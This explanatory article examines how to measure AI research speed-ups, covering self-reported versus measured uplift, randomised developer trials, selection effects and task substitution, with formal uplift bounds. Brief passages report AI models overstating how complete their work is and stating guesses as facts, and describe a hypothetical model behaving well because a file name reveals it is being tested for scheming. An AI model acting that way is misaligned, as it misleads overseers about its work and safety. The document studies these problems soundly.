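# Telling real AI research speed-ups from persuasive but flawed output

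## What is AI uplift, and why is it hard to judge one's own?

AI uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with access to AI than they would without it. A researcher who finishes a project in two weeks with an AI assistant, and says it would have taken four weeks otherwise, is claiming an uplift of two. An uplift of one means AI made no difference, and an uplift below one means it slowed the work down.

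The researcher calculates the speed-up by dividing the time the project would have needed without AI, say twenty working days, by the ten days it took. The twenty days is a guess about what would have happened, which statisticians call a counterfactual, because nobody did the project without AI. Repeating it without AI now wouldn't give the true figure, because the researcher already knows which ideas fail and would finish sooner than on a first attempt.

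Even the figure of ten is less certain than it looks. In an experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, some software developers found it hard to log their hours because they often worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent (a model that carries out a many-step job by itself) ran in the background. It is not obvious how to divide that time between the two tasks.

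The researcher also cannot see whether the result is sound. They have presumably read the code and the write-up and found them convincing, but they would also find them convincing if the work contained an error they had missed. The AI's own account of the work is unreliable too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September of that year, reports from staff's daily use that the model often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims.

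Self-reported uplift is users' own estimate of how much AI helps them. Measured uplift comes from timed tasks, graded output or other records that do not depend on the user's opinion. The two can differ widely. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. "Gets done" can also refer to either speed or value. METR argued in a May 2026 note that a big gain in speed may bring a much smaller gain in value if people drift towards tasks that AI has made quicker. The researcher with the two-week project is talking about speed.

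### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much the researcher should worry about soundness depends on the task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts reliably agree on. Proving a theorem is a crisp task because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check an AI's proof line by line.

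A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. But a fuzzy task can still be easy to grade. Almost anyone can check an answer about whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it.

The difficulty arises on hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers erred at random, a company could hire more of them and the mistakes would cancel out, but reviewers who share a blind spot will agree with one another and still be wrong. One hard-to-supervise task is deciding how much a good score on honesty tests reveals about how an advanced AI would behave in a position where it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely test this directly by putting the AI in that position and watching.

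Bowkis and colleagues give a historical example from physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light supposedly travelled, despite a lack of supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Agreement among competent people had been a poor guide to the truth for decades, and physicists corrected the error because someone could eventually run an experiment.

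Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, ranges from crisp tasks to ones that depend on judgement. Writing the code for an experiment is fairly crisp, but deciding what the experiment shows often is not. Work that looks crisp can also involve judgement calls that are easy to miss. For example, an AI agent doing red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from another model) has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read the transcripts. A researcher could check every line of the code and still miss that the experiment tests the wrong thing.

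Some of the field's work is conceptual research, which produces an argument, definition or framing that no experiment or proof directly tests. For example, Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, while other writers reserve it for an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The choice of definition affects which systems count as schemers and what a test for scheming should look for, but no dataset will show that one definition is correct. A researcher who asks an AI to argue for either definition will probably get a fluent case, and can rely only on their own judgement to assess it.

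### What a randomised trial adds

The missing twenty days are an easier problem, because a randomised trial can estimate them, at least on average. Becker and colleagues asked experienced developers to list real jobs from their own software projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Because the jobs were split by chance, the group with AI and the group without should contain about the same mix of easy and hard work, so the group without AI can stand in for the counterfactual. Any difference in average time that is too big to be luck must then come from AI.

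They defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that S = −50% means jobs took half the time with AI, and S = +100% means they took twice as long. To turn this into an uplift in speed, take 1 ÷ (1 + S). The two scales are easy to confuse. A 20% cut in time is an uplift of 1.25, and a 50% cut is an uplift of 2.

The developers described their jobs before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a job. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, when the code becomes wordier or a developer splits one job into three. The developers also sent their work through each project's normal review, usually by another developer, and their recorded times included making the reviewer's corrections. This kept quality roughly level between jobs done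 with and without AI. Review may not always achieve this, since some developers in the later METR experiment said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

A trial can also randomise people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). It randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. Participants could not pick a convenient task, and anyone can check the outcome, which is the script's running time. But the design compares one model with another, so it cannot show how either compares with no AI, and a result for one script may not carry over to other research.

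Any trial would have given a slightly different estimate if the random assignment had come out differently, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that makes the estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the trial, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. Suppose a trial estimates a 15% cut in time, with an interval from a 35% cut to a 10% increase. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with AI having no effect and equally consistent with a large gain. People often read such a result as proof of no effect, but it means the trial was too small or too noisy to tell. If the interval had run from a 25% cut to a 5% cut, it would be hard to argue that AI had no effect.

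The interval accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, the distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. METR had a serious problem with selection effects when it repeated its developer experiment, starting in August 2025. By then, some developers stayed away because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others took part but held back certain tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. AI helps most on tasks like these, so the estimate was probably too low.

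Selection can bias a survey in the opposite direction. When METR surveyed technical workers about AI in early 2026, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply than sceptics, the average answer would be too high. In either case, collecting more data the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

### Errors about time and errors about quality

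In a hypothetical project to test whether a certain model schemes, the researcher could be right about the time AI saved but wrong about the finding. The project took ten days with AI, and the researcher estimates that it would have taken twenty without. A colleague of equal skill did a matching project by hand in twenty days, so the estimate is right. But the AI assistant named the test file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test behaved well because it could see the name and tell that it was in a test. Bowkis and colleagues give this file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher is unlikely to make, which is also why a reviewer may not think to look for it.

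In a second case, the test is clean and the conclusion holds, but the colleague needed only nine days. The true uplift was 0.9, so using AI added a day, though the researcher still believes it saved two weeks. The lost day and the mistaken opinion of the tool do much less harm than a false assurance that a model does not scheme.

The errors can also combine. If someone notices the file name a month later and the researcher spends another ten days redoing the work, the project took twenty days and the uplift was one, meaning no speed-up. If nobody notices, the recorded uplift stays at two. A study that times people without checking their work will therefore count undetected mistakes as speed-ups.

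Errors about time and errors about quality differ most in what it takes to correct them. Randomly choosing which tasks to do with AI, and timing them all, can expose an error about time without anyone needing better judgement than the researcher. Exposing an error about quality takes a good judge. For crisp tasks one is often available, and it is sometimes a program. For hard-to-supervise tasks the obvious judge is another expert, who may well share the researcher's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make this worse, since an AI trained to win human approval will tend to keep making the mistakes that humans do not catch.

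### Where the estimates end up

Errors in judging one's own uplift matter because AI companies use such judgments as safety evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company based its finding about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Its experience with developer trials had made it doubt that people can accurately report how AI affects their own work.

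Anthropic still relied on staff impressions in September, when it named its own day-to-day use of Mythos 5.1 as the most significant factor in judging that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It also cited some company-wide measures of the pace of progress. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a good deal of internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also relied partly on staff reports, including employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

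Some of this reliance comes from the effort that the alternatives take. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. It lists staff surveys among the most straightforward ways to do this, and notes that randomised trials take significantly more effort.

Whether it is more dangerous to overrate or underrate AI models depends on the decision. When a company asks whether its models have become powerful enough to need stricter safeguards, the danger is that staff will underrate them. That judgement can be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early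 warning threshold. Handing alignment research to AI agents is a leading proposal for making very powerful systems safe, and for a company that plans to do this, overrating the agents is the worse mistake. Managers who overestimate the time saved will finish their safety work late, but they will notice the delay. If they overestimate the quality of the research, they may release a dangerous system because they believe the research has shown it to be safe.

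## How did developers' estimates compare with timed results?

The best evidence on errors in estimating time still comes from the trial that Becker and colleagues ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code. When a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

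Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. Together, the forecasts implied that AI would cut working time by 24%. After the study, the developers estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR's write-up of a later experiment (METR, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. In terms of uplift, the developers expected about 1.32, estimated 1.25 afterwards, and got 0.84.

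Outside experts' estimates were less accurate than the developers'. After reading a description of the trial, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut in time on average, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

Tasks that the developers expected to take a long time usually did, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They also had some idea of where AI would help. They did not slow down on tasks where they forecast a saving of a third or more, and they slowed down most where they forecast the smallest savings. So developers may be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at estimating how much time it saves.

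### How task times became a percentage

The simplest estimate, the ratio of the average times, is that tasks took 34% longer with AI. This makes AI look worse than it was, because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, as can easily happen by chance. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

Becker and colleagues corrected for it by fitting this equation to the data:

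log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. α is the baseline constant, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced F.

Adding β to the logarithm of a time multiplies the time by e^β. The equation therefore represents AI as changing every task's time by the same percentage, which is more plausible than the same number of minutes when some tasks take ten minutes and others take four hours. The published result corresponds to a β of about 0.174, which means tasks took 19% longer, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The standard error, which measures how much β would vary by chance, is about 0.079. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side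 of β runs from 0.019 to 0.329, or from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers logged their own hours, and those hours contradicted their estimates. Screen recordings gave a similar result to the logs. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' logs.

The slowdown also persisted under assumptions that strongly favored AI. About 12% of tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate how long corrections would have taken. When they assumed an hour of corrections for each unreviewed task done without AI, and none for those done with it, the slowdown fell only to 14%.

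### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. These findings are tentative because 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably.

Three of the five supported causes concern the setting. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The projects were large and complicated, and several developers said that the AI edited unrelated parts of the code. The projects also depended on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a strange-looking line has to stay to keep older software working.

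A fourth cause is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all reported having to modify the code it wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing it by hand.

The fifth is over-optimism itself. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had noticed it was wasting their time, they could have stopped using it, and the worst possible result would have been roughly no effect. They kept using it, presumably because they thought it was helping.

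One participant's account is consistent with this. The developer maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and spent about 31 hours over a month of weekends on 19 pieces of work. When asked for new tests, the AI agent didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files, so the developer had to check every result and rewrite the prompt. After enough rewriting, the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. It was also surprisingly poor at turning web standards into code, because it tended to rely on outdated versions from its training data.

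One test-writing job took this developer four hours and twenty minutes instead of the expected hour. That proves little by itself, because the job might have taken even longer by hand, and the developer both overestimated and underestimated many tasks, with and without AI. The average over many tasks is much better evidence than one overrun.

The ten causes that the trial left open are these:

| Possible cause | What the trial found |
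| --- | --- |
| Developers used AI too much because they were in an experiment | Some said so, but the slowdown did not clearly differ between them and those who used AI as normal |
| The tasks were unusual | They were ordinary work, but on the short side, and excluded design discussions and reviewing other people's code |
| Developers did more on each task when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, which could be chance, and those who reported expanding their tasks slowed down less |
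| Developers did the AI tasks at worse moments | They chose the order after the coin flip, though none reported doing this |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | Possible, though nobody raised it during recruitment |
| Developers preferred ease to speed | Some found AI less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First drafts were worse with AI | Corrections after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which could be chance |
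| Developers lacked skill with the tools | Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest |
| Developers had to wait for the AI | Waiting took about 4% of their time on AI tasks |
| Developers did not get the most out of the models | They rarely tried expensive methods, such as generating many attempts and picking the best |

Most of the six causes with evidence against them are ways the experiment could have gone wrong. Developers rarely used AI on tasks that barred it; the researchers found it in 3 of 54 recordings of such tasks. Abandoned tasks don't explain the result, since developers who finished everything they had committed to still slowed down by 21%. Old models don't explain it either, because most developers used models close to the best available at the time. An unfamiliar code editor, the way of measuring time and the choice of equation also made little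 difference.

### Why the developers did not notice

The trial provides much stronger evidence that developers misjudged their speed than of why they did. Most plausibly, they confused effort with time, since half an hour of prompting, waiting and skimming may feel shorter than half an hour of typing. The jsdom maintainer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but did not think it was faster. In recordings, developers spent somewhat more of their time idle when they could use AI.

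*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) offers some support for this from much simpler tasks. Its 1,237 participants predicted their unaided times accurately but expected to be much faster with AI than they were. Actual times with and without AI did not differ significantly, though people reported less effort with AI. They did not make the same mistake when they imagined help from another person, so the error isn't just a general tendency to overrate help.

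In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. On the easier versions, AI increased the time from 60 seconds to 70 because using the chat window took longer than doing the task. Trying the AI first did not correct participants' expectations, and those who had already used it were less inclined to agree that working alone was quicker. The software developers also learned little from experience, as their average estimate of the speed-up moved from 24% to 20%.

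A one-minute puzzle is very different from two hours of programming, and these participants mostly made predictions rather than looking back on finished work. Still, it is useful to see the same error in people who had no professional stake in AI and were not working on a million-line project.

### Objections to the trial

The sample was small, with only sixteen developers. Each worked both with and without AI, which removes most of the noise from differences in skill, and three quarters of them slowed down. But the confidence interval only just excludes zero, and an alternative method that accounts for chance in the selection of both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. It would not be very surprising if the true effect on these developers had been close to zero.

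The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even the bottom of the interval, 2% longer, is 22 percentage points from what the developers believed. A month after publishing the trial, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown. It had considered leading with that finding, but decided that this would not do justice to the slowdown it had measured.

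The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, went further, arguing that the error bars were meaningless. The usual calculation assumes that the time for each task depends only on whether that task allowed AI. But developers chose the order of their tasks, so they could have been tired by the fourth task or more practised by the eighth. Recht would have preferred the researchers to publish only the plain averages and the raw data.

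This is a fair criticism, and Becker and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an effect of task order. But the plain averages show a larger slowdown, 34%, and METR has since released the data. If AI really cut the developers' time by 20%, some other factor, such as task order, must have made the AI tasks take about 49% longer (1.19 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.49). Recht does not believe that either, and accepts that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

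Another common objection is that the developers were beginners with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no real difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster. A second developer, who had slowed down, later corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. Including them brings the gain for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to AI agents, doubted that inexperience was a major factor because the tool was not hard to learn.

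The trial's most serious limitation is that it covers only one setting, experts working on old, complicated projects. These developers are probably among the people whom AI of that period helped least. Becker and colleagues say the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI speeds up the writing of new software but helps less, or even does harm, on long-established projects. They found no study designed to test this.

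Other studies suggest that AI's effect depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 16 comparisons of programming with and without AI. On average, AI raised productivity by a moderate 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. But the true effects seemed to vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a bell curve, AI would reduce productivity in roughly a quarter of settings. A slowdown among expert maintainers is therefore compatible with a gain for most programmers.

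A single trial cannot show how much results would differ if other researchers ran it with other people and projects, so one reanalysis of the 2025 trial used typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials. The best estimate hardly changed, staying between 10% and 20% more time with AI, but the range of uncertainty became much wider. With variation typical of economics, the average effect across such trials could lie anywhere from a 55% cut in time to a near tripling. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

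Those odds are far too weak to support a general claim that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025. The 16 developers still misjudged their own speed, but the size of their error could also differ a lot between settings.

### The follow-up that could not keep its control group

METR's second experiment, begun in August 2025, used newer tools, including AI agents. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR published these results in February 2026:

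| Experiment | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The minus signs mean less time, so AI now appeared to speed developers up. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. Michels and colleagues wrongly took it to mean that the original developers' slowdown had barely changed.

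Both of the newer intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that the data behind them leave out some developers and tasks. The developers who stayed away because they didn't want to do half their work without AI were the ones who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave reluctant developers less reason to accept the restriction.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks. This can make the measured speed-up too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 50. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI makes easy, the experiment measures a cut of only 10%. The coin flip cannot correct for this because it applies only to tasks the developer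 has submitted.

The study also lost tasks after the coin flip, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long ones, leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR considered this a smaller problem than the missing developers and the withheld tasks.

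Developers also had difficulty logging their hours while an agent worked in the background. Unlike the selection problems, this could push the estimate either way. Counting all the waiting time makes AI look slow, while counting only the minutes spent typing prompts leaves out some of the attention the task took.

METR thinks the figures probably understate the gain. It believes developers were getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

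A reanalysis of the public data gives a rough sense of how much missing tasks and developers could have biased the result. Across the whole sample, AI cut time by about 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and the developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the best cases in the data, the overall cut would be about 20%. But this is guesswork, since the withheld tasks may have been far better suited to AI than any that developers submitted. One participant admitted avoiding the kind of task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without, a 90% cut.

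The new developers' results are also weak evidence against the idea that AI helps most on young projects. Their projects included smaller and newer ones, yet their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The evidence is weak because the two groups' intervals overlap a lot and the selection was heavy.

The 2025 slowdown was measured with models that are now almost two years old, working on one task at a time under close supervision, so it is not evidence of the size of AI's effect today. Developers may keep misjudging that effect even as models improve, because they still won't know how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's write-up of the follow-up mentions that some developers reported very high speed-ups, but it gives no average of their estimates to compare with the measured times, so readers can't tell whether their errors had grown or shrunk, or whether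 some had started to underrate the tools. It also lists other designs METR might try, such as giving developers a fixed task.

### Do perceived gains exceed measured gains in other studies?

In the wider literature, results based on developers' perceptions are also more favourable than those based on objective measures, though the contrast is less stark than in the 2025 trial. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) systematically reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It classified each productivity result in the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Of the 90 results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of the 77 based on objective measures, 55% were positive and 14% negative.

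Perceived results were more favourable than objective ones, but most objective results were favourable too. The comparison is fairly rough because it counts the direction of each result and ignores its size, and the perceived and objective results often come from different people doing different work. Some papers contributed several results, which makes the statistical test unreliable, and Wittig and colleagues describe the test as exploratory.

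Michels and colleagues claim a much larger gap. In their less systematic review, self-reported gains and those reported by AI companies are at the top of the range, independent measurements are at the bottom, and the extremes are about 70 percentage points apart. They compare the 2025 trial with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain, and attribute the difference to the method of measurement alone because both involved models of a similar age. That conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic's staff and open-source maintainers have different jobs and work on different code, so some of the difference could be real. Within the trial, where the same people gave the estimates and did the timed work, the gap was 39 points.

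Part of the difference between perceived and objective results may come from the questions researchers ask. Wittig and colleagues point out that many surveys ask developers whether they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". A developer who disagrees might mean that AI made no difference or that it made things worse, and the answer doesn't show which. The 2025 trial avoided this problem because its exit survey let developers enter a number below one if AI had slowed them down, but on average they still reported a speed-up.

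## Why can a large speed-up bring a smaller gain in value?

Developers might overstate what AI does for them even if they could time themselves perfectly, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. When AI makes some kind of task faster, people do more of it, which is known as task substitution. METR gives the example of researchers who have AI build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the speed-up is real, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

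METR's May 2026 note distinguishes "old tasks", which a person would do in a typical day if AI were not available, from "new tasks", which they choose once it is. New tasks include any that they still do by hand. The note then defines three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the old tasks take without AI than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the new tasks take without AI than with it.
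- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable a person's output is with AI, for the same hours of work.

Under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

People who think about their current work will therefore tend to report too high a number, even if they estimate every task's time correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day, half of it on coding and half on other work such as reading, planning and writing up. Without AI, they finish one unit of either kind of work per hour, so a day produces 4 units of code and 4 units of other work. The value of the day is

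value = √(code × other work)

which comes to √(4 × 4) = 4. Under this formula code is worthless without any other work, and each extra unit of code adds less than the one before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the same formula to infer uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic produces.

Now suppose AI makes coding four times faster and doesn't help with anything else. If the researcher codes for h hours, the day is worth √(4h × (8 − h)), which is highest when h is 4, so they should still split the day in half. They then produce 16 units of code and 4 of other work, worth √(16 × 4) = 8.

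| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the old tasks (4 code, 4 other) | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 1 + 4 = 5 hours | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |
| Value of an eight-hour day | 4 | 8 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Time for the new tasks (16 code, 4 other) | 16 + 4 = 20 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 |

An honest researcher could report any of four speed-ups, depending on the question. If asked how much faster they could do their pre-AI job, they would say 1.6 times. If asked how long today's work would have taken by hand, they would say 20 hours, which is 2.5 times as long as it takes with AI. Producing something equally valuable without AI would take 16 hours (8 units of each kind of work, worth 8), or twice as long. They could also say that AI makes them four times faster, which is true of their coding.

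Questions about speed often don't specify which tasks they cover. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have been answering them with their new tasks in mind, and so overestimating their gains.

The gap between the three measures of uplift grows quickly as AI improves. If AI makes coding k times faster, uplift is 2k ÷ (k + 1) on the old tasks, √k when measured by value, and (k + 1) ÷ 2 on the new tasks. With k = 2 these are 1.33, 1.41 and 1.5, so the choice of measure hardly matters. With k = 100 they are 1.98, 10 and 50.5. Uplift on the old tasks can never reach 2, because the four hours of other work remain however fast the coding gets.

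### Why the inequality holds

Uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on the old tasks because the researcher could keep the old mix and do 1.6 times as much of everything. The 6.4 units of code would take 1.6 hours and the 6.4 units of other work would take 6.4 hours, which fills the day. That day would be worth 6.4, or 1.6 times the old value. The researcher would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much.

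The upper limit on the gain depends on what the researcher could have done without AI. The new tasks would take 20 hours by hand, so in eight hours the researcher could have done 40% of each type, or 6.4 units of code and 1.6 of other work, worth √(6.4 × 1.6) = 3.2. They chose 4 units of each instead, so the day without AI must have been worth at least 3.2, and the gain can't be more than 8 ÷ 3.2 = 2.5.

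Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, state the result for any number of tasks. Let t⁰ⱼ and t¹ⱼ be the time that one unit of task j takes without and with AI. Let x⁰ and x¹ be the old and new sets of tasks, u(x) the value of a set of tasks, and T the hours worked. Then

uplift on old tasks: A = Σ t⁰ⱼx⁰ⱼ ÷ Σ t¹ⱼx⁰ⱼ = T ÷ Σ t¹ⱼx⁰ⱼ

uplift on new tasks: B = Σ t⁰ⱼx¹ⱼ ÷ Σ t¹ⱼx¹ⱼ = Σ t⁰ⱼx¹ⱼ ÷ T

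uplift in value: V = u(x¹) ÷ u(x⁰)

With AI, the person could do A times as much of every old task in exactly T hours, but chose x¹. So u(x¹) ≥ u(A·x⁰) = A·u(x⁰), which gives V ≥ A. Without AI, the person could do 1/B as much of every new task in exactly T hours, but chose x⁰. So u(x⁰) ≥ u(x¹ ÷ B) = u(x¹) ÷ B, which gives V ≤ B.

This proof assumes that the person works the same number of hours with and without AI, knows how long each task takes, and picks the tasks that produce the most value. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much, and that AI doesn't change what counts as valuable.

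The economist A. A. Konüs worked out the mathematics in 1924 for the cost of living, where statisticians must choose between pricing the goods people bought before prices changed and the goods they bought afterwards. Here, tasks take the place of goods, and the hours each task takes replace its price.

The gain in value depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out the two extremes. If every unit of code needs a matching unit of other work, the researcher in the example keeps the old mix and all three measures are 1.6. If code can fully replace other work, the researcher should code all day, and the gain in value is four. A fivefold speed-up on a tenth of someone's work raises their output by 8.7% in the first case and 400% in the second, so a company that knows only how much faster AI makes coding knows little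 about what it has gained.

The developer trials measured something closer to uplift on old tasks, because developers listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. Some of these may not have been old tasks, since developers could use AI outside the experiment and may have had it in mind when choosing what to work on. But to the extent that they were, such a trial misses whatever people gain by rearranging their work around AI, so its result could understate AI's value even if every recorded time is correct.

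### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. A buyer who would never have paid the full price benefits by less than the full discount.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Each app now takes minutes instead of months. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

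A single Cadillac task can dominate someone's estimate of their speed-up. In a hypothetical example from METR's survey write-up, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. The academic would not have given up 120 hours of other work for the website, so it is worth less than that, but presumably at least the four hours they spent. If it is worth six hours of ordinary work, the week was worth 42 hours instead of 40, an uplift in value of 1.05.

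Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that this partly explains why many workers say they feel two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

Work that people wouldn't have done without AI can still be valuable. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude. Some of it was dashboards, but it also included documentation, testing and repairs to badly structured code that had been getting in their way. One engineer used AI to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built themselves. AI may have added a lot of value there, but time saved is not a meaningful measure when the person could not have done the task at all.

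Substitution can also be hard to see when a study groups tasks into broad categories. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that using Claude's chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They assumed that Claude cuts the time for 11% of work by 80%, and based the 11% on the tasks that made up jobs before AI. But the 80% came from requests that people sent to Claude. Someone who used to translate legal documents may now also ask for translations of paragraphs that nobody would have bothered to translate before. Claude could make translating those paragraphs five times faster but speed up the legal documents much less.

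### What "4x" can mean

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4x on average, compared with having no AI. Its system card did not give the wording of the question. Ryan Greenblatt responded with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which explains several things that such a number could mean. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

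- Serial labour acceleration of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having all its staff do everything four times faster without AI, including meetings and thinking.
- Parallel labour acceleration of 4 means that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, with similar skills and knowledge but no AI.
- Current work acceleration of 4 means that the work the company did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.
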